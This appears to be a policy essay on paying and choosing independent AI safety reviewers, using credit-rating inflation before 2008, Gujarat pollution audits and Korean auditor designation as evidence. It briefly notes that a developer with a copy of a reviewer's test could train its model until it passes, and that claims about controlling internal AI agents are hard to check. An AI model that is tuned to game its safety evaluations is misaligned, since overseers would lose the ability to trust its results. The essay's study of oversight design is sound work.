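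Jeon and Lovo call this the "regulatory license" view, after work by the legal scholar Frank Partnoy. If a high rating makes a bond cheaper to hold under the rules, issuers will pay for the rating whether or not anyone believes it. An agency with official status can therefore keep its customers even after losing its reputation. Jeon and Lovo note that the main agencies remained very powerful after the crisis, which fits this view. They think both views contain some truth, however.

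Supporters of independent verification organisations rely on a legal benefit to persuade developers to join an optional scheme, but if a certificate automatically protected a developer in court, the developer would want the cheapest and easiest certificate available. California's legislators dropped that kind of protection from SB 813 before they passed it, which may have made reputation more effective there. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit is only relevant evidence, so a judge or jury can give little weight to a report from a reviewer with a poor record. Illinois will require every large developer to retain an auditor, so a weak reviewer may find clients there even if nobody trusts it.

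A new competitor can also be stricter than the incumbent, according to a study of insurance ratings that Jeon and Lovo cite. A. M. Best had a monopoly until Standard & Poor's entered the market. Standard & Poor's used tougher standards, probably because the strongest insurers wanted a rating that would set them apart. A developer that sells itself as the careful choice might hire a strict reviewer for the same reason, but only if its customers notice the difference and care about it.

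### How the condition applies to AI

Because there are so few frontier developers, a specialist reviewer will usually depend heavily on each client. If five developers each provided a fifth of its income and an adverse verdict had a 50% chance of losing the client, that verdict would cost the reviewer 10% of its income on average. If being caught giving a false favorable verdict would lose it every client, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught were above 10%.

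Nobody knows how likely a developer is to drop a reviewer that criticizes it. After SecureBio published its finding about GPT-5.5's refusals, OpenAI invited it back to test GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although it allowed only four days for Astra. The small number of qualified reviewers probably helps protect critics, and a developer that publicly dropped one would attract suspicion. But this evidence covers one developer in one year, and SecureBio's criticism was fairly mild.

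The chance that a reviewer is caught endorsing a false claim depends on the claim. If a reviewer says that a released model reliably refuses dangerous requests, thousands of users will test that within days, and anyone can publish a counterexample, so reputation should work quite well. It should work badly for claims that a model can't help much with a biological weapon, or that a company controls the AI agents it uses internally, because outsiders can't easily check them.

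Even after an accident, it would be hard to show that the reviewer had lied. The developer might have changed the model after the review, or asked the reviewer too narrow a question. A reviewer that had four days with a model could reasonably say that it ran out of time. Because these explanations would often be true, a dishonest reviewer could use them too.

Finally, being caught in a bad review hurts a reviewer only if its clients care. Bond investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so they have a reason to stop trusting the agency. An AI developer's customers might lose nothing in an accident that harmed strangers. They could keep buying the product, and the developer could keep hiring the reviewer.

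### The licence as a substitute for reputation

Scholl argues from this history that reputation would fail to keep independent verification organisations honest. The rating agencies had government approval too. If an employee thought a package of mortgages didn't deserve the top rating and refused to give it, the bank would take the package to a more compliant competitor and the agency would lose the business immediately. Penalties for inflated ratings came about a decade later and, in Scholl's account, never threatened an agency's survival.

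Scholl finds the same weakness in financial audit. Accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but he says governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain.

Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict reviewers. Building buyers usually want a strict fire code, even if the builder would prefer a weaker one, because they don't want the building to burn down. But some AI buyers might see light oversight as a good sign, because it suggests the developer is focused on features. If he is right, a reviewer known for strictness could lose clients.

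Advocates of licensed reviewers reply that the government can revoke a licence, as Scholl acknowledges. Revocation improves on reputation in one important way, because a reviewer without a licence loses its practice even if its clients want to keep it. The comparison with rating agencies is also a little unfair, since Hadfield and Clark want governments to keep measuring whether reviewers meet a public standard, not just give them official status.

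But revocation increases the penalty for getting caught, not the chance of it. In the four-client example, the reviewer already stands to lose everything and still gains by shading. To deter shading, the government would have to find more of the bad verdicts itself. If it secretly repeated one review in ten, the expected loss from shading would rise from $0.4 million to about $1.2 million, more than the $1 million the reviewer expects to lose by being honest. The government would need its own skilled testers and access to the same version of the model that the reviewer tested.

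The government would also have to be willing to act on what it found, which is doubtful when it has only a few reviewers to license. A smaller penalty, such as a year without new clients, would be a more credible threat, but the government would have to check more often to compensate. If losing a year of new business cost the four-client reviewer $2 million instead of $8 million, the government would have to catch at least half of all shaded verdicts to make honesty as profitable as shading.

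## Credit ratings before 2008: did payment by issuers inflate the verdicts?

Critics of developer payment usually point to the credit rating agencies, which gave their highest grade to thousands of mortgage securities shortly before the market for them collapsed. Issuers paid for those ratings, but they also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, which held up much better, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Economists have tried to measure how much of the error payment caused.

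A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and how much lenders would recover if it defaults. Ratings run from AAA, the best, through grades such as A+ and BBB- to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or junk. John Moody sold the first ratings in a printed volume in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond yields even though no law referred to them then, so investors seem to have learned something from them.

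### How regulation made ratings hard to avoid

American law doesn't generally require a company to get a rating. But because regulators make low-rated bonds expensive or impossible for many institutions to hold, a company without a good rating loses many potential lenders.

Only some agencies' ratings count for these rules. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, put the number of agencies with official status at ten. Three of them, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings by some accounts, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Issuers could still put pressure on these three, because an issuer rarely needed all of them and could drop whichever was strictest.

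The rules also gave buyers a reason to favor generous ratings, since highly rated securities were cheaper for them to hold. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted this legal pressure among the causes of inflated ratings. In 2010 Congress told regulators to take ratings out of their rules, but regulators have found it hard to stop relying on them. The Federal Reserve's 2020 rules for buying company bonds during the pandemic still referred to ratings, as Mandel (2020) points out in *Credit Rating Agencies*.

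### Why issuers began to pay

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging companies in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is cheap photocopying, but the evidence for it is mainly that copiers spread at about the same time.

Issuers also had more reason to pay. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970 and defaulted on its short-term debt, which made investors nervous about other borrowers. A sound company could reassure them by paying for a rating. It could also share private information with the agency, which Becker and Milbourn note is considered only if the company pays.

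By February 2008 S&P was charging companies at least $67,500 for a bond rating, with special terms for frequent issuers.

### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

Between 1970 and 1974 the two main agencies rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's had switched to charging issuers and the other agency had not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference to study company bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's rating of each bond served as a benchmark for the other agency's, because anything that made the bond safer or riskier should have affected both.

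While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise cut issuers' interest rates by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

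The published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. An agency paid by issuers would have the most reason to be generous with these bonds.

However, the comparison can't show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 because it lacked information that companies gave to Moody's. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* supports this reading. In that study, more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher profits later. These agencies also became more accurate and quicker at predicting default, compared with agencies that charged investors.

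Both accounts could be partly true. Weaker companies have the most to gain from a generous agency, but they may also have the most to explain in private. The link with expected fees is harder to explain by shared information, though large issuers may have shared more. Issuer payment probably made ratings somewhat more accurate and somewhat more generous. The same could happen in AI if developers gave better access to reviewers they paid.

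### What happened when Fitch became a serious competitor

Fitch was founded in 1913 but remained a minor agency until new managers rebuilt it after 1989, partly by merging with rivals. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch was a stronger competitor.

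As Fitch gained market share, ratings from the two older agencies became more favourable and a poorer guide to bond prices. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, a typical amount, S&P's ratings rose by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

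The clearest result is that ratings predicted default less well where Fitch had a larger market share. Where Fitch's share was small, a company with a junk rating was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one with an investment-grade rating. Where its share was large, the ratio was only 2.2. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the sample contained only 186 defaults and Fitch chose where to expand. But Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had moved into industries where defaults were harder to predict.

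Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost every company bond sold to the American public, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, giving the agencies less reason to be careful.

This is a warning for proposals to license several competing AI reviewers, unless the government can measure whether each of them meets its standard.

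### How a pool of mortgages became an AAA security

A mortgage-backed security starts with a pool of home loans. The issuer sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches, which absorb losses from the bottom up. For example, the bottom tranche might absorb the first 5% of losses and a middle tranche the next 5%, so the senior tranche would lose money only when losses exceed 10%. An agency rates each tranche by estimating how likely losses are to reach it. The issuer wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because AAA debt carries the lowest interest rate.

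Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled them from many securities into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which they also divided into tranches. Much of this new debt received an AAA rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes CDOs as a new source of demand for the lower-rated tranches.

Suppose a CDO buys the middle tranches of 100 pools, and its AAA investors lose nothing until the CDO has lost 25% of its value. If ten pools each lose 8% of their loans, their middle tranches lose 60% of their value and the CDO loses 6%, so its AAA investors lose nothing. If house prices fall across the country and all 100 pools lose 8%, the CDO loses 60%, and its AAA investors lose nearly half their money. The rating therefore depends heavily on how likely the pools are to fail together. American house prices had not fallen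 sharply nationwide for decades, so the agencies had little data on that likelihood.

The payment process also gave banks more influence than an ordinary company had. According to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), banks could use the agencies' software for free and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If an agency objected, the bank could change the size of the tranches, or pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

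A bank could redesign a CDO in an afternoon to get a better rating, but a company can't redesign itself that quickly. An AI developer is somewhere in between. If it has a copy of the reviewer's test, it can train its model until the model passes, which is why Hassabis wants the tests kept secret.

### When analysts overrode their own model

The best evidence that the agencies knew their ratings were too high comes from the data they used. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the three big agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that actually got that rating. The two shares would have matched if the agency had simply trusted a bad model, but they differed.

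The share of a deal rated AAA often differed from the share the agency's model allowed. In the 2009 draft, the correlation between the two was only 0.49, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. The agency made the AAA tranche larger than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average increase was 12.1 percentage points.

The agency increased the AAA share most for the CDOs that looked worst in the model. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. For the top fifth, it added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different risks had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

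Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons analysts might have for departing from a model, including the experience of the CDO's manager and insurance against losses, and none explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had been adding useful judgement.

The agency also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next category down. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated only BBB. In the draft, they estimate the difference in value at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

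These figures show that the model was not the only problem, but they don't reveal the analysts' motives. They come from one agency, and Griffin and Tang could not see how much each client was worth to the agency.

### Two agencies, one answer

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) bears more directly on the agencies' motives. It distinguishes ratings shopping, which can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest, from catering, in which an agency changes its opinion to match a more generous competitor.

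Of the AAA CDO debt that Moody's or S&P rated between 1997 and 2007, 84.7% had a rating from both, and the two agencies nearly always agreed when they rated the same tranche. If issuers had only been shopping for the agency with the more favorable rating, many CDOs would have had just one. The agencies' private assumptions differed much more than their ratings. In 724 CDOs with detailed data, their estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how likely the assets were to default together differed by 57.6%.

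Rating agencies made adjustments that narrowed the gap between their models' results. When Moody's assumptions would have allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 4% beyond what its own model allowed. Later, the agency that had privately been more worried about a CDO tended to downgrade it further. The analysts' original doubts were well founded, but the published ratings did not reflect them.

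CDOs rated by both agencies even did worse than those rated by only one. For AI, this weakens the case for relying on compulsory publication of every review that a developer commissions. Publication would expose shopping, but it wouldn't help if a second reviewer had quietly moved towards the first one's verdict. It would be safer for the reviewers to submit their findings before seeing each other's.

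### Fees and market share inside the agencies

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Senate investigators found that managers threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*.

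Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, understood the problem. He wrote in a 2007 memo that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" by giving work to the agency that demands the smallest cushion against losses. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* reproduces the passage, including his complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". McDaniel had an interest in blaming the market rather than his own company, but he was also admitting that Moody's lost business when its ratings were accurate.

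S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that regulators had found no evidence that S&P had lowered its standards to please issuers. The regulators had examined more than two million emails, and much of the public case against S&P rested on a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A few emails can't show how often S&P lowered its standards, so the statistical studies matter more.

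### How many AAA ratings the agencies later cut

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 mortgage-backed securities, according to a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing statement quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. It did so 9,029 times in 2006 alone, or more than 30 times each working day. Only four American companies had the same rating in 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion in mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

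The agencies still gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007, according to the Center for Public Integrity. During the same two weeks, on 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and thousands more downgrades followed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agencies eventually cut the vast majority of the AAA ratings to junk.

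Some investors in downgraded securities still got their money back. But downgrades did damage even without a default, because institutions that could hold only investment-grade debt had to sell. Insurance Journal reported that Senate investigators called the sudden downgrades perhaps the "immediate trigger" for the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission instead called the collapse of the housing bubble the spark.

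### Bad models, bad data and bad rules

The Senate investigators blamed fees, the drive for market share and pressure from banks, but also inaccurate models, too few staff and regulations that rewarded high ratings. Mortgage lenders had lowered their standards, and some borrowers and lenders lied about the loans. Even an honest agency that trusted the loan data would have given too many AAA ratings.

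Sharma said that almost nobody had foreseen the fall in house prices. Griffin and Tang reply that market prices between 2003 and 2005 implied CDO losses of 35% only once in 763 years, so it is hard to believe that such a rare event happened by chance. Their reply is weak because investors may have got their optimism from the ratings.

Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* offers a more useful test. From July 2007 to June 2009 almost nobody issued new subprime securities, so S&P had no new subprime fees to gain by keeping its old ratings high. The article argues that removing a reason to inflate ratings doesn't make an agency able to produce accurate ones. That seems right, but S&P still had a reason to avoid admitting past mistakes, and it still wanted the same banks' other business.

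The agencies' record on company bonds is the strongest evidence in their favour. They rated these bonds under the same issuer-pays rule for more than thirty years, and in Becker and Milbourn's sample no company that S&P rated AA- or better defaulted within three years. Ratings can therefore be useful even when issuers pay for them, at least where borrowers publish their accounts and no client is very important to the agency.

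Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern of errors:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Errors favour issuers, especially valuable ones | 84% of one agency's adjustments enlarged the AAA tranche; larger issuers got more favourable mortgage ratings |
| Bad models and data | Published ratings follow the model, whoever the client is | The agencies lacked data on joint defaults, but one agency often overrode its model |
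| Regulatory reliance | Errors gather at the grades that the rules reward | AAA tranches were similar in size across very different CDOs |

Griffin and colleagues cite the research behind the first row's evidence about larger issuers. They also cite a finding that agencies' standards were loosest in the markets where fees were highest.

The explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. An agency with a generous model wins business, so it has little reason to look for the model's faults. A rule that rewards AAA ratings makes issuers willing to pay more for them. Ideally, an experiment would give two groups of analysts the same model, have issuers pay one group and a common fund pay the other, and compare their ratings, but nobody ran that experiment on rating agencies.

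### The same problem in simpler loans

The next best evidence comes from cases where the agency and its methods stay the same but a downgrade costs the client more at some times than at others. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found such cases in company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, a market of about $900 billion.

The interest rate on Disney's $2.25 billion loan from 2005 depended on the company's credit rating. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed the rate, but a further downgrade to A- would have added 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency that judged only the risk of default would ignore whether a downgrade raised Disney's interest rate.

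When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade in a given quarter, a drop of about a quarter from the average rate. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also held for the same loan over time, so it can't simply reflect the kind of company that chooses such a loan.

Herpfer and Maturana also tested some rival explanations. The effect persisted after a crash in commodity prices that everyone could see, which suggests that it did not depend on companies hiding bad news from the agencies. It also appeared at every starting grade, which counts against the explanation that regulation made agencies reluctant to push companies into junk. A flawed model of default risk is also an unlikely cause, because it would not be expected to produce more lenient ratings when the interest rate is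 about to rise.

The study undermines the agencies' claim that inflated ratings were a problem only for complex products. The effect in these loans is modest, though, and the study doesn't show that fees caused the mortgage disaster.

Banks that made the loans charged more when the rating agencies' conflict of interest was greater, so they seem to have understood the conflict. They were also quicker to sell such loans. Investors who later bought the loans got less compensation for the conflict, which suggests that flattering verdicts do more harm to readers who know less about the reviewer's incentives.

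### Penalties that came late

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its mortgage ratings. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million, a little over a third of the $2.26 billion that Becker and Milbourn report as its 2007 revenue.

Both agencies promised in the settlements to protect the quality of their ratings, and issuers continued to pay them. Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood weakened after the settlements. Agencies' behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, so neither the crisis nor the threat of lawsuits seems to have changed it.

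### Ratings that investors pay for

A few agencies still charge investors rather than issuers. The best known is Egan-Jones, and its ratings provide a way to check those of issuer-paid agencies. According to research that Griffin and colleagues cite, S&P's ratings of company bonds improved after Egan-Jones began to rate the same companies, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to understand. One possible reason is that S&P's errors became easier to see.

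Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that when the issuer-paid rating is more favourable than the investor-paid one, some companies borrow from lenders such as banks instead of selling bonds to the public. This suggests that bond buyers discount the more favourable rating. James disclosed that he had worked as a paid expert for S&P in lawsuits over its ratings.

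Investors have a stake in the ratings too, though. Someone who owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and may have to sell it. McDaniel made the same complaint about investors in his memo. An AI customer that has built its business on one model might likewise prefer not to pay for bad news about it.

An investor-paid agency can be useful alongside the main issuer-paid one. Similarly, a small AI reviewer paid by customers or donors could check a sample of the models that developer-paid reviewers have approved, and each would know the other might expose its mistakes. The small reviewer would need access to the models similar to that of the developer-paid reviewers. Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rating agency, did not need such access to the companies it rated because companies publish their accounts.

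### Which kind of rating AI review resembles

AI review looks more like the rating of CDOs than the rating of company bonds. Moody's and S&P could rate a company without its permission, so the company gained little by refusing to pay. Becker and Milbourn explain that an issuer of a complex security could prevent a rating by withholding the data. A developer can do the same by refusing access to an unreleased model. After release, outsiders can test some of the model's behaviour without permission.

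The clients are similarly concentrated. Each new AI model may also need new tests, so a reviewer's success with the last model is weaker evidence of its accuracy with the next, whereas analysts rating company bonds had decades of defaults to learn from.

However, AI developers currently have less to gain from a good verdict, because a favourable report won't automatically bring them cheaper borrowing or more customers, as an AAA rating did for issuers. The pressure on reviewers would increase if governments bought only from developers with favourable reviews, or if insurers based their premiums on the reviews.

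AI safety reviewers also publish more than a grade. A credit rating reduces the analyst's judgement to a few letters, and Moody's was producing more than 30 top ratings a day. A report on one AI model can describe each test and its result, so readers have a better chance of noticing a weak argument.

The biggest difference from AI safety reviews is that credit ratings can be checked, because borrowers eventually either repay or default. Those outcomes came too late for investors in 2007, but they let researchers check thousands of ratings. An AI reviewer might approve 20 models a year. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first disaster would come after about 50 years on average, and one disaster would reveal little about the reviewer's general accuracy.

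Griffin and Tang mainly compared the figures the agency's model produced with the figures the agency published. Both existed on the day of the rating, so the comparison did not depend on later defaults. An AI reviewer could likewise keep its raw test results, its first draft and a record of every change it made after the developer saw that draft. An overseer could then check whether those changes nearly always favoured the developer, without waiting for an accident.

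## Whether it matters more who pays or who chooses the reviewer

Bond issuers both chose and paid the rating agencies, so we can't tell from the mortgage collapse which power did more harm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers took both powers away from factories in a randomised experiment with pollution auditors. South Korea and England have at least partly separated the two by letting audited bodies keep paying while someone else chooses the auditor. The US Senate voted for a similar plan for credit ratings, but it never took effect.

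### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to send an annual audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases.

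The rules already contained several safeguards that reformers now recommend for AI reviewers. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet auditors and plant representatives told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Proper sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

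Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's cooperation in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, that needed this kind of audit. Chance put 233 of them in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

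- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
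- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants in the old system without warning their auditors. The researchers could then see how often auditors in each system had reported illegal pollution as legal.

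| Readings | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particles in boiler smoke: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particles in boiler smoke: colleges' readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but return visits found that 59% did. Most auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Assigned auditors did this much less often, but they still put 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% on return visits, which suggests that some of them were still inventing numbers.

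Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers assigned it than when the plant hired it. It is therefore unlikely that the new system produced more honest reports only because more honest firms volunteered for it. This is strong evidence that a reviewer's honesty depends partly on its contract.

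A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

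The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board rarely punished small violations severely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up fewer than 10% of its actions when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest audit therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it. An AI developer that expected no consequences from a bad review would have a similar reason to ignore it.

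Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results might have weakened after two years, for example if the colleges had begun to collude with the auditors.

A second trial tested whether more government inspections would have the same effect. According to the team's report to its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), extra inspectors raised visits from about two to about four per plant each year. The board cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

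### Why the parts of the experiment can't be separated

Supporters of a pooled fund for AI reviewers, including Raji and colleagues, cite this experiment. But 473 plants were too few to test each part of the new system separately, so every plant in it got four changes at once: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the work. The experiment therefore can't show that the pool itself mattered.

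Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts of the reform would have failed alone. If a pool had paid auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants would have picked lenient ones. If auditors had been assigned but paid the old fee, they could not have afforded the sampling. With a higher fee but no return visits, auditors could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant, and gone on inventing readings. With return visits alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be known as lenient, because plants would still have hired them.

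The researchers do have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which began in the second year. Pollution readings in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus started. Readings in the old system did not jump. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it is hard to see why else auditors would suddenly have found more pollution.

There is weaker evidence that the checks mattered too. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately when one of their plants had recently had a return visit, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

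The source of the money probably had the least effect. If a plant had to accept an assigned auditor and pay a fixed fee whatever the report said, the auditor would have nearly the same reasons to be honest as one paid from a pool. A pool would still help a little, because the plant couldn't delay or dispute payment after a bad report.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012. They needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme that the court had created, so the changes began only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials can't choose them either. J-PAL says industries pay a fixed cost for their audits. Gujarat therefore seems to have taken the choice of auditor away from polluters and fixed the price, while still making them pay.

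It also left out the return visits. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports that officials were still checking audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to take new samples. None of the officials explained why. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have had some influence.

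Under the permanent system, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment's comparison of auditors' readings with independent ones. The best available check is *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). It examined audits of 26 industrial units, including power plants and refineries, for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Some of the auditors' chimney readings didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous sensors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five did so incorrectly.

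CAG doesn't say whether the mismatches favoured the plants, so they aren't evidence that assigned auditors biased their reports towards the plants. The mismatches do suggest that the auditors were careless and that the board wasn't correcting them, perhaps because it was understaffed. The state had cut the board's permitted staff from 728 to 505 in 2018, although the number of industries it oversaw had more than tripled since 2008. Random assignment alone gave the auditors no extra reason to work carefully.

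Odisha, another Indian state, planned to go further. In an order to medium-risk industries, the state's pollution control board said it would select auditors at random and pay them itself, while plants would pay the board a set yearly fee (OSPCB, 2017). This would have been a small levy with assigned reviewers, which many AI reformers want. But 3ie reports that as of 2019 Odisha had changed nothing, and plants still certified their own compliance. Odisha had no existing body of private auditors to assign, and its lawyers would have had to defend the change under the existing pollution rules.

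In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that assign auditors at random. When an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails if the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, argues that this makes the audits merely advisory. It adds that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, and that a government report may not be impartial about a government company. The state could therefore override a bad verdict on a factory it owns, even if the auditor is independent of the factory.

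### South Korea's appointed auditors

South Korean company auditing provides a cleaner test of whether it matters who chooses, because the regulator sometimes picks the auditor while the company still pays. From 1991, the regulator appointed auditors for companies that looked likely to manipulate their accounts. After Daewoo Shipbuilding hid huge losses, the government extended the practice to companies that had done nothing suspicious. A listed company now chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three years.

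Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* found that designation, as Koreans call this appointment, was associated with less earnings smoothing. Managers smooth earnings by moving profits between years to make a business look steadier than it is. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) examined the older rule for suspect companies and also concluded that designation may improve audits, but called for more research.

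However, designated auditors made no significant difference to one common measure of accounting quality in 980 observations of companies on the main Korean exchange in 2019 and 2020, after researchers controlled for other differences between companies. These were the rule's first years, so it may have been too early to measure an effect.

Companies also dispute what the favourable studies measure. One popular measure is discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend on managers' judgement, such as estimates of how many customers won't pay their bills. A fall in these accruals could mean that auditors stopped managers from manipulating the accounts. Companies told Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* that it could also mean that designated auditors accepted only the most standard treatment and refused reasonable alternatives. A reviewer that can't lose its client may be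 too strict because it wants to avoid trouble with the regulator. In AI, such a reviewer might fail a model for missing paperwork and spend little time on whether the model was dangerous.

The first companies designated under the new rule regained the right to choose their own auditors in 2023. The Korean study *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* found that audit quality fell after designation ended, most clearly between the last designated year and the year after. But audits at these companies were about as good as at companies that had changed auditors for other reasons, so the fall may have happened partly because a new auditor needed time to learn the business.

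Designation also raised audit fees. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that about half of listed companies had designated auditors under one rule or the other, and that fees had soared because companies had lost bargaining power. A company unhappy with a designated auditor's price can't simply switch to another firm. Gujarat's experiment avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

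Designated auditors in Korea charged higher fees and worked longer hours, which also complicates the comparison. Some of the improvement in accounts may have come from the extra hours rather than from the auditors' independence. If so, a company that voluntarily paid for more hours might have got much the same benefit.

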